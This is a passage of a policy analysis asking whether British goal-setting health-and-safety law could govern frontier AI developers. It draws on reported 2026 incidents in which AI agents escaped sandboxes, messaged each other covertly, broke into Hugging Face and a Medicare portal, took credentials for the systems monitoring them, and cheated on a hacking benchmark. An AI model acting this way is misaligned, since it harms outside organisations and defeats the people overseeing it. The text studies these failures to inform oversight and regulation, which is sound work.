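### How one duty can be both too weak and too strict

Löfstedt noted that small businesses struggle to interpret "reasonably practicable" and may therefore take precautions that are "either excessive or insufficient". Whoever applies the phrase must decide what it requires, so the result depends on that person's knowledge, incentives and time.

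A workshop cutting engineered stone and a company running a nuclear reactor both have to do what is reasonably practicable, but the workshop is likely to do too little and the reactor company too much. The workshop may go years without seeing an inspector, and it loses business if it raises its prices. If the owner decides that a mask is enough, probably nobody will object until a worker falls ill. A reactor's designers must convince full-time specialists before anyone can build it. Those specialists risk blame for an accident but gain nothing from a cheaper power station, and the operator can often pass the cost to customers or taxpayers.

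A single change to the wording could therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. Lloyd Nail, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025) that Fingleton's new test would matter well beyond nuclear power. If the government applied it to the whole Act, workshops that already spend too little on dust control could find it easier to defend themselves. A direction to ONR would affect only the nuclear industry.

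## Does frontier AI meet the conditions under which goal-setting worked?

The earlier cases suggest that a general duty controls a risk best under these conditions:

- Someone can estimate the risk. The cost test gives no answer when estimates are thousands of times apart.
- Firms have good practice to fall back on. Laboratories could handle nanotubes in fume cupboards they already owned.
- Duty-holders know more than the regulator and have reason to act on it. Arconic knew how its cladding burned and hid the results.
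- A competent inspectorate can enter and stop the work. New Zealand had only two mines inspectors before Pike River.
- The people exposed have a voice. Trade unionists and public representatives helped vet genetic engineering.
- Small accidents give warning before large ones. The Flixborough bypass ran for two months without trouble.
- Information reaches the regulator. Defra's voluntary scheme for nanomaterials attracted eleven submissions.

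A technology can do well without meeting all of them. Genetic engineering did, for example, although at first nobody could estimate its risk.

### Why fixed rules would go out of date

The best argument for a general duty on AI developers is the speed of the technology. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that this length was doubling about every four months. The Robens Committee found that a new safety regulation took five years on average, which would allow time for

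60 months ÷ 4 months = 15 doublings

Fifteen doublings would make the tasks about 33,000 times as long. If models could do an hour's work when officials began drafting a rule, they could do about 16 working years' worth when it took effect. This is only an illustration, since the trend may not last, officials can write rules faster than they did in the 1960s, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. But at the same rate, even a rule that took one year would arrive after three doublings.

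Regulators could decide which models to cover by the computing power used to train them. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, and each year better methods halve the number needed for a given level of ability. After five years, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations and fall outside the rule. The threshold could also become too broad, because cheaper computing would bring many routine models above it. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues noted that American reporting requirements from the previous year applied to systems more advanced than any that then existed.

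A rule that names a particular test can also go out of date. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved before that July. Then a large group of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet and looked for answers. Most of the agents soon found the correct answer by cheating, which the test's published code made easy. A high score would then be weak evidence of a model's ability. A regulation that named ExploitGym would still require developers to use it until ministers changed the regulation, whereas a duty to test models adequately would require developers to find a better test.

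### Good practice has little time to form

The same speed makes it harder to establish good practice, which most firms rely on to meet a general duty. HSE published its precautions for nanotubes within ten months of the Edinburgh study, which was quick by British standards. Its guidance on engineered stone took about 16 years. At the current rate, AI models would in ten months be handling tasks more than five times as long as those they handle now.

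AI developers have some established practice to follow, because computer security specialists have long isolated software they do not trust. OpenAI ran its agents in isolated virtual computers, called "sandboxes", and gave many of them no internet access, but the agents got around both precautions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A developer therefore cannot assume that the usual precautions meet its duty, and has to work out what else is reasonably practicable.

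That requires an estimate of the risk. Developers can measure some warning signs. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as the run went on, though it had improved its monitoring with hindsight. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. But calculating a rate would also require counting the times an incident could have happened and did not. The count is even less useful for estimating how likely an escaped agent is to cause a disaster.

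### What happened in 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. Their agents found a way to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI meant many of them to work alone, and some reached the internet without permission. In July, during tests of their hacking ability, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them carried out the attack, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to pass the tests, though the break-in did not improve their scores.

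Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, then announced the incident on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

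The Australian government waited much longer to hear about a breach of its own systems. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using government emails and text messages. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI sent the message to an email address for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

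Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling people, but had learnt to tell them sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia is considering making such reports compulsory, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

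On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on US government websites that summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the agents found keys for accessing data at the Department of Education, and that they took public information from the financial regulator and reposted it elsewhere. The agents do not seem to have disclosed anything that was not already public.

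Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that they had broken into three organisations' systems only after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to check. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had apparently left the models with internet access, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing.

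### Who was best placed to control the risk?

In its statement on AI, HSE describes health and safety law as resting mainly on the idea that whoever creates a risk is "best placed to manage and control" it. The incidents support this as far as knowledge goes. OpenAI, unlike any regulator, had records of what its agents did and how they reasoned. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. The company could also change its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

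But as at Aberfan, the organisation with the best information did not act on it in time. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed after repairs. Hugging Face caught the agents first, although it had far less information about them.

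Developers have some reasons to act. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, its second halt in three months. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now uses a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to make its models behave as people intend. But OpenAI took much of this action after the Hugging Face attack became public. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned of "internal pressures" in AI companies that discourage clear discussion of dangers.

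Supporters of goal-setting can reasonably reply that detailed rules might have done no better. A rule in 2025 requiring sandboxes and no internet access would have required much of what OpenAI was already trying to do. A general duty to keep agents under control would have covered the research model behind most of the attack, while a rule that applied only when a company released a model would not. Under the reasoning in *Chargot*, a prosecutor would have had to show only that OpenAI had not kept its agents under control, and OpenAI would then have had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

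Such a duty would also have become stricter as soon as the attack became public, because developers could no longer call a similar escape unforeseeable. This is a good reason to have a general duty, but it does not show that one would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI already had strong reasons not to let its agents break into another company.

### Did the incidents give early warning?

Small incidents preceded the attack on Hugging Face. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had been required to stop work then, as Cuadrilla was required to stop pumping after a tiny earthquake, it would have had those 46 days to find out what was wrong. The company acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

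An early incident is useful as a warning only if somebody notices and understands it. OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", and it did lead Anthropic to find its own breaches and OpenAI to search its records for others. But the Medicare breach had happened three weeks before the attack, and OpenAI did not find it until afterwards.

Future warnings may be harder to notice. AISI's research suggests that as models become more capable, their ways of breaking a task's rules could become harder to detect and more damaging. AI agents may also be able to interfere with the systems that monitor them, whereas earthquakes at a shale gas well cannot interfere with the seismometer. During the July incident, the agents obtained credentials for the sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring.

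One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a personal opinion, but it would be risky to assume that several small escapes will always come before a large one. We also learn little from escapes about other dangers, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon.

### Inspectors and the people exposed

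In Britain, different bodies hold the power to stop dangerous work and the most knowledge of frontier AI. HSE's inspectors can enter a workplace and prohibit an activity, but HSE says it is still building its expertise in AI. AISI tests the most advanced models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost all the frontier models from major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

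That access depends on voluntary agreements and on the American government. The Trump administration blocked it for a time, and Narayan announced that testing had resumed on 12 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The British government has since proposed powers to inspect AI companies and make them test their models (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The Commons was considering the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

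Ministers have resisted a power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that they replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

Independent specialists can investigate when a company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published their own report on the Hugging Face attack. METR wants the outside experts in such investigations to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

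The people exposed to these risks have much less say than workers in a factory with union safety representatives. Hugging Face and Services Australia had no comparable role in OpenAI's tests. Australian politicians questioned OpenAI in October, but only after the breaches, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

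The British public wants more control over AI, but that support doesn't give anyone a right to see a safety test or object to it. In YouGov polling that City AM reported in September 2025, 96% wanted audits of powerful AI systems and 90% wanted developers to obtain approval before training frontier models. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety.

### Could the 1974 Act already reach an AI developer?

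Ministers have said that section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which covers suppliers of articles for use at work, applies to AI. They had been asked whether testing regimes existed for software that controls machinery, for software that designs equipment and for software that helps people make decisions that affect safety. In a written answer from 2022 or earlier, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, they said that the Act requires any testing necessary to ensure safety but does not specify how to do it. Suppliers must develop tests good enough to show that their product is safe.

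This is a very pure form of goal-setting. It could be useful against a company that sold a British factory an AI system that made the factory's robots dangerous. It would probably not have applied to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

Section 3 looks more promising because it concerns how an employer runs its business, including research. If a developer in London tested an agent without proper containment, and the agent could escape and shut down a hospital's computers, the developer might be exposing patients to a health risk. After the Science Museum case, a prosecutor would not have to wait for a patient to be harmed. The events of 2026 would also make it much easier to argue that a reasonable person would have recognised the risk.

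However, section 3 covers only risks to health and safety. Stealing code or looking at health spending statistics does not by itself endanger anyone, so a prosecutor would have struggled to use section 3 against breaches like those of 2026, even if a British company had caused them. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who loses control of a capable hacking agent creates a risk to safety, whichever system it enters. This seems plausible, but a court might reject it.

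Most frontier developers are also outside HSE's reach. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, although the American-owned Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. HSE could in principle inspect an office in London but not one in San Francisco.

Neither HSE nor ministers seem to be planning to regulate frontier developers under the 1974 Act. HSE's statement on AI deals mainly with workplaces. Ministers rely on existing regulators, and the three that IBTimes UK names cover data protection, competition and communications; HSE is not among them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Narayan has told developers "do not release the system" if they cannot adequately control the risks. That advice would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests.

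British employers must report certain dangerous occurrences at work even if nobody is hurt. HSE plans to consult in 2026/27 on changing these reporting rules. It could use the consultation to consider near misses involving AI, but its statement does not mention adding them.

### How frontier AI compares with the conditions

| Condition | Frontier AI in 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can estimate the risk | Not met | Developers can measure some bad behaviour, but not the chance of a disaster |
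| Firms have good practice to fall back on | Partly met | Computer security offers a starting point, but agents have escaped from sandboxes |
| Developers know more than the regulator and have reason to act on it | Partly met | OpenAI had the best information but missed or misjudged several warnings |
| A competent inspectorate can enter and stop the work | Not met | HSE has powers over British workplaces and AISI has the expertise, but most developers are abroad |
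| The people exposed have a voice | Not met | They have no say in tests and may learn of them only after a breach |
| Small accidents give warning before large ones | Partly met | Smaller escapes came before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI did not stop the tests |
| Information reaches the regulator | Partly met | OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, but 83 days after it happened |

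## What would goal-setting law for frontier AI require, and how close are current laws?

A goal-setting law for frontier AI would need a general duty on developers, plus most of the stricter controls that Britain has added to its general duty. The European Union has come closest, but its AI Act does not require companies to get a regulator's approval before they train or release a frontier model. California and New York mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

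### Nine layers of control

| Layer | What it would mean for AI | British precedent | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | Developers keep the risks of training, testing and releasing models as low as reasonably practicable | Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act | Before the Act, no safety statute covered about five million workers |
| Recorded risk assessment | Developers write down each model's hazards and the precautions against them | COSHH assessments | Nobody calculated the forces on the Flixborough bypass |
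| Codes with legal weight | Developers follow the code or prove that another method works | Approved Codes of Practice | New Zealand never wrote many of the codes its coal mines needed |
| Incident reporting | Developers report escapes and near misses within days | Reports of offshore oil and gas leaks | Arconic hid its fire tests on cladding |
| Notification | Developers tell the regulator before a large training run | The 1978 rules on genetic manipulation | Inspectors did not know what chemical plants were doing |
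| Accepted safety case | Developers persuade the regulator before training or release | The 1992 offshore regulations | Piper Alpha's operator never had to justify its precautions in advance |
| Stop rule | Developers suspend work when a measurement reaches a set limit | The magnitude 0.5 limit for shale gas | Cuadrilla was free to continue for eight weeks after its first earthquake |
| Inspectorate | Inspectors can enter, investigate and halt work | Prohibition notices | New Zealand had two mines inspectors before Pike River |
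| Burden of proof | An accused developer proves that it could not reasonably have done more | Section 40 of the 1974 Act | Prosecutors rarely know what precautions were open to a firm |

The general duty would have to include harm to computer systems and data as well as risks to health and safety. It would also have to apply from the start of training, so that it covered research models that nobody plans to release.

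An AI code of practice could go out of date within months, much faster than the noise code in *Baker*. Following the code should therefore not protect a developer whose own tests show that the recommended precautions no longer work.

### Which models need the strictest controls?

A regulator cannot examine every AI model closely, so the law needs a way to pick out the dangerous ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three measures. The first is the computing power used in training. It is a poor guide to danger, but developers can forecast it early, so the paper proposes using it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. The second is a capability threshold, which triggers extra safeguards when a model can do something specific, such as break into a well-defended network unaided. The third is a risk threshold, which sets how likely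 a given level of harm may be. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to rely directly on risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using them to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability tests when deciding whether to go ahead.

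Suppose the government decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a billion-pound cyberattack. Analysts expect that once a model can carry out a certain kind of break-in, 20 criminal groups a year will try to use it, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The added risk is roughly

20 × 1/1,000 = 2% a year

which is 20 times the limit. Safeguards that block 95% of the attempts would bring it down to 1 in 1,000. The ability to carry out that break-in becomes the capability threshold, and any model that has it needs safeguards that block 95% of attempts. But if each group's chance of success is really 1 in 100, the safeguards have to block 99.5%.

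The method is therefore only as reliable as the estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warn that it gives developers a reason to produce low ones. Its advantage is that someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a company has spent heavily on a particular model. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that decision.

### Who should accept the safety case?

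*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI endorsed a version of this for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), writing that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity, making it hard to write them as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

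OpenAI's training safety procedure is fairly demanding, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report looking for flaws in the safety case, and the team has to answer it. Each of the senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also plans to pause every affected run if a new problem might invalidate the safety case. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage.

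The automatic pause is useful because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. But it might not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff did respond to an alert and decided the test could continue. The plan to reopen a safety case improves on Britain's early safety reports for chemical plants, which would probably have missed a sudden change like the Flixborough bypass.

The weakness is that OpenAI's own executives accept or reject the safety case, whereas an offshore operator has to persuade HSE, which earns nothing from the oil. OpenAI wants auditors to have enough access to check the argument, but unless they can block a run, the company that wants the model still decides. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the plan is enough, but thinks OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of present practice if it carried out the plan fully.

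An outside regulator would also have to know what a good AI safety case looks like. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about AI safety cases "nascent". HSE had a similar problem in the 1980s, when it had no specific criteria for judging safety reports from chemical plants.

### One model under two regimes

Suppose a British developer trains a research model on hacking tasks and does not plan to release it. Four weeks into training, an agent gets through a gap in its sandbox and sends a harmless question to a public website. The developer can close the gap in a day, but checking the sandbox for other gaps would mean a pause costing £40 million. It thinks a serious escape would do £1 billion of damage, and that a full check would prevent one. The value of pausing is therefore

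chance of a serious escape × £1 billion

Under a general duty with a disproportion factor of 3, the developer must pause if the chance is more than about 1 in 75. The manager in charge of the run guesses that it is 1 in 1,000, and a security specialist guesses 1 in 20. If the duty is the only control, the developer can accept the manager's figure and carry on.

| Stage | General duty alone | All nine layers |
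|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer decides that its sandbox is good enough | The developer notifies the regulator, which tests the safety case and can refuse it |
| An agent reaches the internet | The developer weighs the cost of pausing and continues | A stop rule requires the developer to suspend training and report the escape |
| Restart | The developer never stopped | Training resumes once the regulator accepts a revised safety case |
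| Using the model to help build its successor | The developer decides | The developer needs a new safety case |
| After a serious escape | A prosecutor shows that the developer lost control, and the developer must prove that it did what was reasonable | The same, but the court can also compare the developer's conduct with what it promised in its safety case |

The layered regime could still fail. The regulator might accept a bad safety case, as an inspector once trusted Henry Bedson's reputation at Birmingham, or nobody might notice the escape. The regime would also impose a £40 million pause that might prove unnecessary. A developer under the general duty alone might choose to stop anyway, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but under the layered regime an optimistic manager could not decide alone whether to continue.

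### What current laws require

The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice supplies the detail. A company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which is similar to how Britain's Approved Codes work.

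California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The largest developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use recognised standards. According to CalMatters, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law sets a high threshold for such risk, which includes risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

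New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), the usual complaint about goal-setting law. The final version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But it also creates an office that can make further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York could make its requirements more specific without passing another Act.

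The position in early December 2026 was:

| Regime | Layers it has | Layers it has in part | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | General duty, risk assessment, code with legal weight, incident reporting, notification | Stop rules, which companies that sign the Code set for themselves; burden of proof, for companies that do not follow the Code; power to halt, since the Commission can order a model off the market | No regulator has to accept a safety case before training or release |
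| California's SB 53 (in force) | Risk assessment | Incident reporting, with a narrow definition; general duty, since developers must follow their own frameworks | No notification of training runs, accepted safety case, stop rule or power to halt work |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Risk assessment | As in California, plus an office that can make rules | As in California |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None in law | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No court or regulator can enforce it |
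| United Kingdom (no frontier AI statute by autumn 2026) | For health and safety risks from work: general duty, risk assessment, codes, incident reporting, inspectorate, burden of proof | None specific to frontier AI | No notification, safety case or stop rule for AI, and no duty covering purely digital harm |

Britain has more of the layers of goal-setting law than California, but they apply to the wrong risks for frontier AI. If the British government wanted a frontier AI law, it could copy much of the structure of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

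Current laws also focus more on released models than on those still in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law, covers models the company has deployed externally, but internal models only "in some cases". A research model can therefore do serious damage before most of the required checks take place.

The American definitions of an incident leave another gap. Under the RAISE Act, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. California's definition is nearly identical. The Medicare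 breach injured nobody, so OpenAI could probably have argued that it did not have to report the breach. Britain's duty to report dangerous occurrences at work, even when nobody is injured, is a much better template for catching early warnings.

Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from adding new substantive obligations in several areas. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws. Her version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

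### How much should the law add?

HSE thinks existing law is broad enough to cover AI in the workplace. It has worked with the nuclear and environmental regulators on trying out AI in nuclear installations, and has studied how AI affects safety at major-hazard sites. This approach suits places HSE already inspects, but not most of what frontier developers do.

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. They say governments should make each company set up its own system for finding and controlling risks, and then oversee it, much as a leash lets a dog explore while someone keeps hold of it. California's law is already close to this. But a company can comply with such a law by faithfully following a weak plan. Even a good system can miss an unfamiliar danger, as Nypro's system for normal hazards did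 when the company built the Flixborough bypass.

Schuett and colleagues would also give regulators a standard for judging the plan, such as a principle that frontier systems should be safe and secure. They considered nine safety practices separately and concluded that some requirements could already be written as rules. The EU has since done something similar by putting general duties in the Act and most of the detail in a code. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which is plausible for companies this rich, though it was clearly untrue of many stone workshops. Their proposal also relies on regulators to judge companies' practices, which regulators will do poorly until governments build up regulatory expertise.

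Others want government checks before a company can proceed. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. This exception protects companies from a slow regulator, but an understaffed agency could let models through without examining them, which would repeat New Zealand's mistake with its mines.

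Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would start the checks earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that, in an essay on 30 November, he proposed compulsory risk assessments before companies train models or use them internally, along with independent tests and government power to block unsafe models. Evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to improve their safeguards before passing set levels of capability. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants injured people to keep their right to sue a company that has followed the rules. An outdated rule would then protect companies less than the noise code did in *Baker*.

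These proposals would add most of the layers missing from American law, but their effect would depend heavily on when the power to block a model applies. A confidential draft from Anthropic would have allowed models to be blocked only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). If regulators had to prove that a model met this threshold, they would face the same estimation problem that makes the general duty hard to apply. It would be better to require the developer to show that the risk was below the threshold.

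The main objection to waiting for permission is that rivals might not wait. President Trump has argued that strict rules could help China catch up, and his executive order of June 2026 on AI security does not authorise mandatory licensing. At the rate AISI measured, the length of task a rival's models could complete would grow by about 40% in 60 days and about two-thirds in 90. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China to give American companies time to be careful. That would require a sharp change of policy, since officials had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

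A power to shut down AI systems in an emergency would burden companies less, but it has to cover the right systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill would probably not have applied to that attack. It covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

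Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". If nobody could control such a system, asking its developer to take reasonable precautions would make little sense. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. A ban would also be much harder to apply than Australia's ban on engineered stone, because officials would have to identify an uncontrollable AI system before it was built.

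OpenAI proposes limits that could rise as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains models make by reasoning in steps. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal does not say who would enforce the limits. Shale gas regulators had a much easier task because they could use the same earthquake scale for every well.

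Narrower prohibitions may be more practical. OpenAI now believes that responsible developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and a law could require this of all developers. Inspectors could check a network connection much more easily than an estimate of catastrophic risk. But OpenAI had denied many of its agents internet access before they attacked Hugging Face. The law would therefore also have to require developers to test whether the barrier works, and to stop training when an agent gets through it.
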